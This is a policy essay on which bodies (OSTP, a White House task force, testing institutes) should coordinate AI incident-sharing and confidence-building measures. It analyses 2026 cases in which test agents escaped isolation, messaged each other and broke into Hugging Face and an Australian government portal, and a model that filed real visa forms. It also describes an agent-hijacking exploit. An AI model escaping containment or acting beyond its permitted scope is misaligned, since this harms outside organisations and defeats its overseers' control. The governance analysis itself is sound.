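# Who should coordinate confidence-building measures for AI foundation models

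## What the measures are and what a coordinator has to do

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that rivals take, usually by choice, to lower the risk that a misunderstanding or accident grows into a conflict. Examples include a direct telephone line between two capitals and an invitation to observe a military exercise that a neighbour might otherwise mistake for the start of an attack. The practice spread during the Cold War. Researchers and some governments have recently proposed CBMs for artificial intelligence. In 2023 a workshop drew up a set for foundation models, which are large AI models that a company trains on broad data and that it or others can adapt to many tasks. The workshop did not decide who would run these measures.

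States misjudge one another because neither side knows exactly what the other can or intends to do. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop, lists some of the older remedies: hotlines for nuclear crises, reports on arms transfers, rules for how rival navies behave at sea in peacetime, and exchanges of data on troop movements. Most of these give the other side information it would otherwise have to guess.

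Arms control goes further than CBMs because it limits the weapons themselves. A CBM only changes what the other side knows about them, so a government that would never sign a limit may still accept a hotline. Shoker and colleagues give several reasons for keeping CBMs voluntary. Fewer parties have to agree, which makes bargaining easier. A government wary of treaties can join without staking its full credibility. The parties can change or drop a measure that stops working, and one that works can become a formal rule later. Some CBMs overlap with arms control, since the troop data exchanges on their list were obligations under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe.

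Domestic AI regulation governs how companies treat consumers, and an agency or court can punish a company that breaks the rules. CBMs concern dealings between states, and their weakness is that a state that ignores one usually loses only trust. For example, in February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had crossed the United States, China's People's Liberation Army refused to answer a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

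Foundation models do not fit this tradition well. Private companies build most of them, so a measure that binds only governments does not reach the people who hold the information. A general-purpose model is also not obviously a weapon, which keeps it largely outside the United Nations talks on conventional weapons. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a non-binding measure that the parties can revise every few months works better than a treaty would.

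### The measures proposed in 2023

OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, at the University of California, ran the workshop. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and the authors of the proceedings include staff of Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They proposed these measures:

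- Crisis hotlines: direct lines on which governments can ask whether a person or an AI system caused an alarming event, and make clear which acts they would not tolerate.
- Incident sharing: an exchange of reports on accidents and near misses, as in aviation and cybersecurity.
- Model, transparency and system cards: documents in which a developer sets out a model's intended uses, its limits and the results of red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
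- Content provenance and watermarks: records or hidden signals that mark material as AI-generated and help to trace its source.
- Collaborative red teaming: exercises in which several parties probe the same models together.
- Table-top exercises: simulated crises that officials and developers talk through in advance.
- Dataset and evaluation sharing: an exchange of safety tests and of material such as collections of requests that a model ought to refuse.

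### What the workshop concluded about coordination

Shoker and colleagues discuss who would run these measures in one paragraph of their conclusion. They write that several options exist, each with "tradeoffs and drawbacks". Incident sharing, their example, needs money and a reliable third party with enough staff to manage incoming reports and keep the database sound. Participants suggested new offices inside existing agencies, such as the US Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science advisory office, with counterparts in other countries. They also suggested new international institutions that would oversee compliance and distribute benefits to participating states and companies. Two of the breakout groups independently raised the idea of an "IAEA for AI", after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Shoker and colleagues call that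 analogy "potentially problematic" but do not explain why.

Earlier parts of the proceedings suggest other candidates. In its simplest form, incident sharing would be an informal meeting between companies that already know each other. A larger version would resemble the computer emergency response teams that handle cybersecurity incidents in many countries. The proceedings name two possible hosts for exercises, NATO's cyber defence centre and the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research.

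The workshop report does not compare the possible coordinators, describe the drawbacks of an OSTP office, or discuss whether one body could run both a hotline and a database. A report of this kind could reasonably leave that out, but the omission matters because the options differ in kind. A White House office has access to the president, but it changes with each new president. Companies meeting informally know the technology, but they are discussing their own mistakes.

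Participants also doubted the incentives. They imagined rewarding states that accept monitoring, starting with access to testing facilities, but Shoker and colleagues concede that shared data may not tempt countries such as the United States and China, which already have plenty. Weaker states may suspect that the measures would disadvantage them, and that suspicion could make intrusive verification politically infeasible in the near term. These doubts apply especially to the most ambitious option, the institution that oversees compliance, because it would require the most of its members.

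### The jobs of a coordinator

A coordinator is the body that gets a measure adopted and keeps it running. The role includes at least six jobs, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another.

A coordinator has to define what a reporting scheme covers, which the 2023 participants left unresolved. They separated dangerous new abilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, from large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. A model that breaks out of a test without anyone misusing it fits the first category only loosely and doesn't fit the second.

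Next, the coordinator has to receive, check, classify and store reports. This intake work takes most of the staff and money. Companies will not send candid reports unless the coordinator can protect trade secrets and users' privacy. Shoker and colleagues point to tools that other industries use for this, including anonymised data, encryption, non-disclosure agreements and security audits.

Passing on warnings is a separate skill. The coordinator has to get information quickly, across companies and borders, from the person who has it to the person who can act on it. An organization that keeps excellent records may still be unable to do this if its staff don't know whom to contact.

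Convening can be a large job. Locked Shields, the annual cyber exercise of NATO's cyber defence centre, drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. In low-trust settings, the difficulty is getting rivals to attend at all.

Confidence-building measures need checking wherever one party would otherwise have to take another's word. Outsiders struggle to verify system cards because the cards often describe a base model they cannot obtain. A rival state may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do. Provenance tools also need checking, because paraphrasing can strip a watermark from text and ordinary compression can remove some watermarks from images.

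The coordinator's last job is to reward participation, or at least to make sure that a company or state that reports honestly is not worse off than one that keeps quiet.

The measures draw on these jobs very unevenly. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Measure | Definitions | Intake | Warnings | Convening | Checking | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | some | little | much | little | little | little |
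| Incident sharing | much | much | much | some | much | much |
| Model, transparency and system cards | much | little | little | little | much | some |
| Provenance and watermarks | much | little | little | some | much | some |
| Collaborative red teaming | some | some | some | much | some | some |
| Table-top exercises | little | little | little | much | little | some |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | some | some | little | some | some | some |

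A hotline needs almost no intake, only a person at each end who is authorized to speak for the government and a rough understanding of what warrants a call. An incident database needs a common form, people who can tell a serious report from a confused one, secure storage, and some reason for companies to report their own failures. Developers publish cards without help, so a coordinator would mainly set the format and test the claims. For provenance, the first job is writing technical standards, which the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, already does. Nothing in the table requires one body to do everything, and the spread of ratings is a reason to expect several.

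### A test case from 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) escaped from tests at OpenAI and broke into other organisations' systems. Two of the break-ins have good records of who learned what and when, which makes them a fair test of any proposed coordinator.

The larger one hit Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and offline, but they found ways to message one another and reach the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, looking for the answers to their test. No person had directed them to attack anyone.

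Signs of trouble had appeared weeks before. Agents began leaving notes for each other on 12 May, and late that month an internal team saw both the notes and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI's full technical report, published in August, adds that on 27 June an alert led responders to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. A day later the agents were on the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with one another. So OpenAI failed to pass on warnings properly within the company before any outsider was involved.

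The agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate more widely, and the next day its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own inquiry, so the two companies could connect the intrusion to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI published a notice about the incident on 21 July. In later updates to that notice, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts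 on four other services, whose owners it was contacting directly.

The two companies were therefore in contact for three days while each held part of the explanation. A shared intake desk that received both Hugging Face's report and OpenAI's June and July alerts might have linked them to each other sooner, but only if OpenAI had thought its alerts worth reporting. Its staff had judged the June alert too minor to interrupt a test.

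News of the second break-in took far longer to reach the victim. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, dates the break-in to the early hours of 19 June in Australia, 18 June in the United States. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the event by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute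 learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month. Whiteman, Gold and Saltman report in *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system* that he told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable. OpenAI answered that it had learned of the event only in August and had found no sign that the agent reached patient records. About four weeks passed between OpenAI's internal record and its email, and the message then took nine more days to travel through the Australian government.

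JFrog, which makes the software that the agents first exploited inside OpenAI, heard much faster. OpenAI told it about the flaw on 6 July, the day after responders found the damage. Software security has a settled custom that whoever finds a flaw tells the maker, and the contacts are known. No comparable custom covered a company whose AI agent had entered a foreign government's website. That seems to explain the four-week delay better than bad faith does, though it does not excuse the delay.

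The portal case also shows how much the definition of an AI incident matters. A common working definition is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm. The agent took aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", so a strict reading might leave the event out of any database. Yet it was serious enough for a prime minister to phone the company's chief executive. The AI Incident Database, an open catalogue that relies heavily on press coverage, lists it as incident 1707. OpenAI, meanwhile, began to write its own rules. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) records its promise in early September to share a framework for reporting attacks by "escaped AI agents". The Tribune's *In world's 1st, AI agent hacks Australian health portal* reports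 that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents entering outside systems.

### Seven questions for any coordinator

Seven properties determine what a given body would have done with the Hugging Face report on 16 July, or with OpenAI's record of the portal breach on 12 August.

- Expertise: can its own staff judge a technical claim about a model? Shoker and colleagues worry about diplomats who negotiate over AI without knowing what models inside their own borders can do.
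- Authority: can it compel a report, or punish silence? Australia had no such power over OpenAI in September 2026, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the government's later plan for a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties".
- Access: can it see the models, the logs and the staff, or only what a developer publishes? OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study the risks of AI systems, examine how its agents had behaved.
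- Independence: does it depend on the parties it reports on? CrowdStrike, a security firm, checked OpenAI's findings as a hired adviser, while METR and Redwood Research published a report of their own.
- Reach: does it connect the companies and countries that matter? In early September, according to MLex, OpenAI described itself as working with dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide, and days later its warning to Australia went to a public inbox.
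- Confidentiality: can it hold sensitive facts without exposing the people who supplied them? The technical report from OpenAI names Hugging Face but calls another affected company only "Organization 1".
- Continuity: will it still be there after the next election, or when a grant runs out? The 2023 participants complained that meetings between governments and AI companies had been sporadic and relied on volunteers.

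## An office in the White House: OSTP and the Super Intelligence Force

The 2023 participants suggested new offices inside existing agencies and gave the example of OSTP, a small staff of advisers within the Executive Office of the President. Presidents have treated such staffs as theirs to reorganize. Richard Nixon abolished OSTP's predecessor in 1973, after some of his science advisers had publicly opposed projects he favoured. Congress responded in 1976 by passing the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act, which created OSTP and protected it from a simple reorganization.

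Under that act the director, whom the Senate confirms, advises the president on science and technology and helps the budget office plan federal research spending. OSTP also convenes the committees through which agencies agree on research priorities. It cannot license a product, inspect a company or impose a fine, and it runs almost no operations. An agency head who disagrees with its advice can take the matter to the president.

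Congress gave OSTP less than ten million dollars a year in the early 2020s. That pays for a few dozen people, and the office borrows the rest from agencies, universities and fellowship programmes. Borrowed staff return to their employers when priorities change, so the headcount varies widely. OSTP had about 135 people at the end of Barack Obama's presidency and roughly 45 during Donald Trump's first year. Trump also left the director's post empty for nearly two years, until January 2019. The 1976 act kept the office in existence throughout, but presidents could still choose not to use it.

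### The National AI Initiative Office

OSTP has already housed one AI coordinator. On 1 January 2021 Congress overrode Trump's veto of the annual defence bill, which contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The act required OSTP's director to set up a National AI Initiative Office with four jobs:

- to support the committee of agencies that plans federal AI research, and an outside advisory committee;
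- to act as the government's point of contact on AI for agencies, companies, universities and states;
- to consult the public;
- to spread the results of federal AI research across the government.

The office had no separate budget line, so agencies were to lend it staff and share the cost. OSTP opened it on 12 January 2021, eight days before Joe Biden took office. Its first director, the computer scientist Lynne Parker, stayed on under Biden, so the office came through the change of president well. It worked on research policy, supporting the agencies' joint research strategy and the planning of a shared computing resource for academics. It did not collect companies' reports of their own failures, which is the most demanding part of incident sharing.

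The office declined later, without any formal decision to close it. Parker left in 2022, and in 2023 the advisory committee that the same act created was urging the White House to fill the director's post. Biden's executive order on AI that October gave the coordinating role to a new White House AI Council under his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back, and handed AI policy to Michael Kratsios, his choice to run OSTP, and the investor David Sacks. The act runs until 2031, and a president cannot repeal it, but by 2025 decisions about AI policy had twice moved to people the act does not mention.

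Diplomacy has suffered from the same turnover. The United States and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with a National Security Council official and an acting State Department envoy leading the American side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that neither the channel nor the envoy's position outlasted the change of administration. It attributes this mainly to staffing by generalists who had neither technical capacity nor authority over frontier (the most advanced) models. If so, a White House coordinator needs specialists who stay when political appointees leave, which is hard to arrange with borrowed staff.

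### OSTP in 2025 and 2026

OSTP has been active on AI since Kratsios was confirmed on 25 March 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026). He helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, which drew more than 10,000 public comments (House Science Committee, 2026), and chaired the White House task force on AI education (Independent Women, 2025). In December 2025, he and the energy secretary met 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, to discuss using AI in government science (Long, 2025).

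All of this is promotion. The July 2026 Asia Society briefing found that Kratsios had not put significant effort into governing frontier models. He has since joined White House talks on testing models before release, which the June 2026 executive order made voluntary. But when Trump wanted someone to coordinate the response to AI incidents that autumn, he chose the director of national intelligence, even though the office the workshop suggested was available and had a confirmed director and long-standing contacts in the industry.

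### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, days after making "super intelligence" the government's official name for AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force is meant to keep America in the lead while protecting Americans' interests, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The Hindustan Times, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, reports that the members also include the vice president and the defence secretary, with Sacks and the former secretary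 of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants.

The charter addresses incident sharing by directing the force to review how the government now learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing legal powers. Industry remains the main manager of risk. A second Hindustan Times article adds that the force will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of breaches and of attempts to bypass their safeguards. The force's report must also cover the possible harm of excessive regulation.

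The charter gives the force 120 days. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that this period began on 15 October, when members adopted the charter at their first official meeting. That puts the deadline at about 12 February 2027, compared with about 1 February if counted from the announcement. The White House can extend the work or transfer the force's functions to a government agency.

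The Super Intelligence Force's first case arose before its first meeting. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it instead. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. The force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Its leaders called immediate disclosure a national security duty, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mechanism for checking compliance and no penalty. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the leaders' warning against "delayed notification"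 and notes that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

That meeting produced two assignments. Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's safeguards). The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models.

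The most detailed guidance has come from agencies outside the force. On 16 October the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer explains, a control incident occurs when an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that defeat limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Developers can share both kinds with the three agencies. The visa case seems to fit the first definition, and an ordinary cybersecurity scheme might have missed it because no one had hacked the model.

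By early December the force had itself published only statements and meeting summaries. On 12 November Michael described progress on national reporting standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The force had not published those standards, and a developer with something to report still had several places to send it, including the three agencies and any department its agent had caused problems for.

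### The case for a White House coordinator

The best argument for putting a coordinator in the White House is that it can get companies and agencies to meet. On 3 December the force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had all signed the voluntary White House accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists dates that the companies accepted, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor. Few other bodies could have brought these rivals together within ten weeks of the accord. The force can also convene the agencies, because its chair oversees the intelligence services and its vice chairs come from bodies with money, investigators and technical staff.

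This is most of what a coordinator needs to run table-top exercises. It would also help a hotline to have a White House official in charge, who can speak for the president without waiting for several departments to agree on a text.

Incident sharing requires patient clerical work, and the force looks weak here because each of its four leaders already runs a large organisation. OSTP would have to borrow staff, as the Initiative Office did. Either body could gather the first twenty reports by telephone, but comparing several hundred, and noticing that the same control had failed at three companies, takes analysts who do little else.

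### Why companies might hold back

The reports would also create legal risk for the companies that wrote them. A good report describes what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that these facts would also be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. A coordinator therefore needs a legal guarantee that reports will not become evidence, and a White House office cannot give one on its own authority.

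OSTP is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets officials withhold trade secrets but leaves companies unsure what will stay private. The force's membership is a further problem. Ferguson's agency can take companies to court, and the Justice Department set up its own AI task force in October to organise criminal and civil enforcement. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that this second body is also the department's main point of contact with the force. No published rule requires incident reports to be shared with prosecutors, but none prevents it, which would probably concern a company's lawyers.

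The force's leaders seem to have recognised the problem. In October they threatened consequences for silence. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article relaying Bloomberg, reports that in November they urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. Accounts differ on who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for organisations whose defences AI has overwhelmed, while CNA's article mentions operators of critical infrastructure. Under Geller's account, Hugging Face would qualify, but OpenAI, whose agents did the damage, might not. The request went to federal agencies, so it would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.

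The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection to companies that exchange data on digital threats, but CNA reported in November that it would expire the following month. Even if Congress renews it, its drafters probably did not have in mind a threat like a model that files visa forms.

Independence is another problem. The force exists to keep the United States ahead, and OSTP routinely promotes American AI. An official in either place who receives an embarrassing report about a leading company has a reason to keep it quiet. The White House can also put pressure on the technical staff below it. In April 2026 it removed the new head of CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, after four days because of his earlier job at Anthropic.

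### Can a law make it last?

A White House office can be a sensible place to start this coordination, even if it is poorly suited to doing it permanently. The president can create the office quickly, and it can work out the forms and contacts before Congress or an agency takes over. The clause allowing the force's functions to pass to an agency fits this plan. An agency has career staff and an annual budget, and it doesn't have to win the attention of each new chief of staff.

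A statute could give the force the legal protection it lacks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the force for having no congressional authorization. No federal law yet requires AI developers to report safety incidents, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* observes, and the bills that would do so have stalled. The elections of November 2026 may change the chances of passing one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, and sees some sign of bipartisan support for mandatory incident reporting to Congress. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin's alternative is to attach AI provisions to bills that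 Congress has to pass, which is how the Initiative Office was created.

OSTP's later history makes this less reassuring. The act secured the office's name and duties but did not require anyone to keep a director in the post or bring important decisions to the office. A law that gave a host agency a fixed appropriation, a staff and a duty to answer each report would be much harder to ignore.

Against the seven questions, OSTP and the force compare as follows. The entries are judgements from the record up to early December 2026.

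| Question | OSTP | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Strong on research policy, thin on testing models | Thin among its leaders, who can call on NIST and the NSA |
| Authority | None over companies | None of its own, though the FTC and Justice Department can act |
| Access | What companies volunteer | What companies volunteer, under pressure from the president's circle |
| Independence | Low | Low |
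| Reach | US agencies and large US companies | The same, plus the intelligence services |
| Confidentiality | Weak | Weak, with an enforcement chief as vice chair |
| Continuity | Office secure in law, staff and priorities not | To about 12 February 2027 unless extended or transferred |

### The 2026 break-ins

Hugging Face had no reason to report the intrusion into its systems to OSTP, which has no staff assigned to receive such reports. A White House official who suspected an AI agent could still have called the handful of American companies able to build one and asked whether a hacking test had gone wrong. A call on the day Hugging Face went public might have helped OpenAI find its link to the intrusion a few days sooner, but only if it had prompted someone to search the logs.

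The force would have had a better chance with the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. If October's demand for immediate disclosure had applied in August, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to the White House as soon as its security team recorded it, and an official could have called the prime minister's office the same day. But no coordinator could have passed on the news in the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in. The delay in Philadelphia was similar. An Anthropic model sent the city's police a false tip in July, but the company did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October.

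It is uncertain whether the White House would have made the call to Canberra. The news embarrassed a leading American company in front of an ally, and press accounts of the force's charter mention no duty to warn foreign governments.

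## National testing institutes: the US CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and their network

Neither OSTP nor the Super Intelligence Force can test a model itself. CAISI, a small centre inside NIST, has more federal staff who can test models than any other agency. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, is larger, and both belong to an international network. These institutes exist to measure what models can do, and coordination is a by-product of that work. A developer that regularly sends its models to a government laboratory already has a contact and a confidentiality agreement there, and whoever reads its report will probably understand it.

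### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created CAISI in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in NIST, which has no regulatory powers over AI. NIST develops measurement methods that industry mostly adopts by choice. By April 2024, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*, the institute had hired Paul Christiano, who once ran a safety team at OpenAI, and more than 200 organisations had joined its consortium. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test major new models before and after release.

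In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took "safety" out of the US institute's name, and it became CAISI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the tasks he gave it: helping industry write voluntary security standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, and looking for backdoors in foreign models. The testing agreements continued after the change, and according to Asia Society, Microsoft, Google and xAI are among the companies that now let CAISI evaluate their models. In the autumn of 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its record dates from its time as CAISI.

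In 2025, CAISI staff found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. By combining them with a way of hijacking the agent's instructions, an attacker could have taken over the computer session, and the attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI privately, and OpenAI fixed the fault within one business day. This was intake, checking and warning on a small scale, and it worked because engineers at CAISI and OpenAI were already talking.

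If a company refuses to cooperate, CAISI cannot demand a model, delay a release or impose a fine. Officials elsewhere in the Commerce Department have more power. In June 2026 the department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the ban lasted nearly three weeks, until Lutnick declared that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

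Lack of money also limits CAISI. It receives $10 million a year, which Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. At $250,000 a person, CAISI's budget would pay for forty people and leave nothing for computing. The UK institute already had more than a hundred technical staff in 2025. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This is some evidence that the companies value its work, though a company might also support CAISI because it prefers a technical centre without powers to a regulator.

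### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society's briefing argues that the officials who understand frontier models best have little authority over them, while the officials with political influence lack staff who can test them. It calls this problem an expertise-authority gap and describes it agency by agency.

- CAISI has the testers and the regular contact with companies. It can only recommend.
- The NSA has strong technical staff, classified facilities and more influence than the others. Its work is attack and defence in cyberspace, so it is likely to judge a model mainly by how well the model hacks. As an intelligence service it is also an awkward partner for early talks with China.
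- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office under Sean Cairncross, helped to draft the June 2026 executive order and has sought the lead on frontier models. It coordinates cyber policy and does not evaluate models. CISA adds operational experience, again mostly in defending networks.
- The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, in a Top Secret setting. With Anthropic they also built classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. Their remit stops at a narrow set of weapons risks.
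- The State Department has a bureau for arms control and strategic stability, which could negotiate an agreement but has no model testers to say whether the other side is keeping it.
- The Treasury has Scott Bessent, who leads the trade talks that produced a new US-China dialogue on AI and who is close to the president. He has a small staff, and his department has little history with AI.

The nuclear laboratories are a partial exception to the argument, because in their field one institution holds the secret knowledge, the test site and legal responsibility for the danger. Congress built that combination over decades, and nobody has done the same for hacking or for AI agents that escape their limits.

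No agency holds the missing authority for the most important decisions, so the word "gap" is also misleading. No federal office has a general power to decide whether a new model may go on sale, and none can demand an incident report. Export controls are a blunt substitute. Moving CAISI's experts closer to the NSA or the Treasury would therefore help those agencies understand models but would not give anyone the power to act on what they learned.

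### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump tried to connect some of these pieces with an order on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how well AI could find and exploit software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. The developer of such a "covered frontier model" may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order does not allow any of this to be read as a licensing requirement. It provides for consultation with the director of NIST but does not mention CAISI.

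An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes Sacks welcoming the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying a release. He added that the process was meant only for models with a real jump in hacking ability. That excludes a model that hacks no better than its predecessor but evades supervision more often, which is closer to what went wrong at OpenAI that summer.

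The agencies met their 1 August deadline for the White House framework for testing AI models, but officials would not disclose its contents or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In late August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

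Secrecy is defensible, since a published threshold could reveal what American hackers can and cannot do, but it also prevents anyone outside the government from checking the results. A classified benchmark may give the president confidence in a model, but it does almost nothing to reassure an ally, and even less to reassure a rival who suspects that the NSA is studying the model in order to use it.

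The order also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of such flaws across agencies. NDTV reports that Commerce and Homeland Security took part, but CAISI did not.

The security agencies have since handled at least one sensitive disclosure. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* describes a joint statement of 2 December from the three offices. American AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the findings with the companies, found no immediate and widespread threat, and did not name the affected systems. This is roughly how a coordinator should handle a dangerous report, but CAISI's name was not on the statement.

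### Leaders, results and the White House

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account from sources familiar with the matter, in which the Commerce Department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring formalities. His replacement, Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned three months later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the resignation on 20 July, and the administration gave no reason for it. NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent leader in early November.

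It also stopped publishing its test results. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public evaluations while agencies carried out the executive order. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's published tests of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models, and asked that publication continue where possible. The Associated Press found in November that CAISI had not resumed its public evaluations. The pause covers its findings about particular models but not all of its work, since CAISI put its name to the guidance on AI agents that NIST, the NSA and CISA released in October.

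Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury results that embarrass the industry. Defenders expect the arrangement to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Companies tend to respond to a coordinator with access to the president, but they may still wonder who else will read what they send.

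### Britain's access to American models

The UK institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. It has fewer local interests to protect than CAISI, because no British-owned developer is comparable in size to the main American ones. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. The institute depends on foreign companies for nearly everything it tests.

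In September 2026 that dependence became a problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners, all of them in the United States. Three weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic launched further models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that ONCD had asked both companies not to share these models abroad until American officials had tested them. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The policy fits the June order, which puts the federal government ahead of "other trusted partners", although the order does not mention foreign governments.

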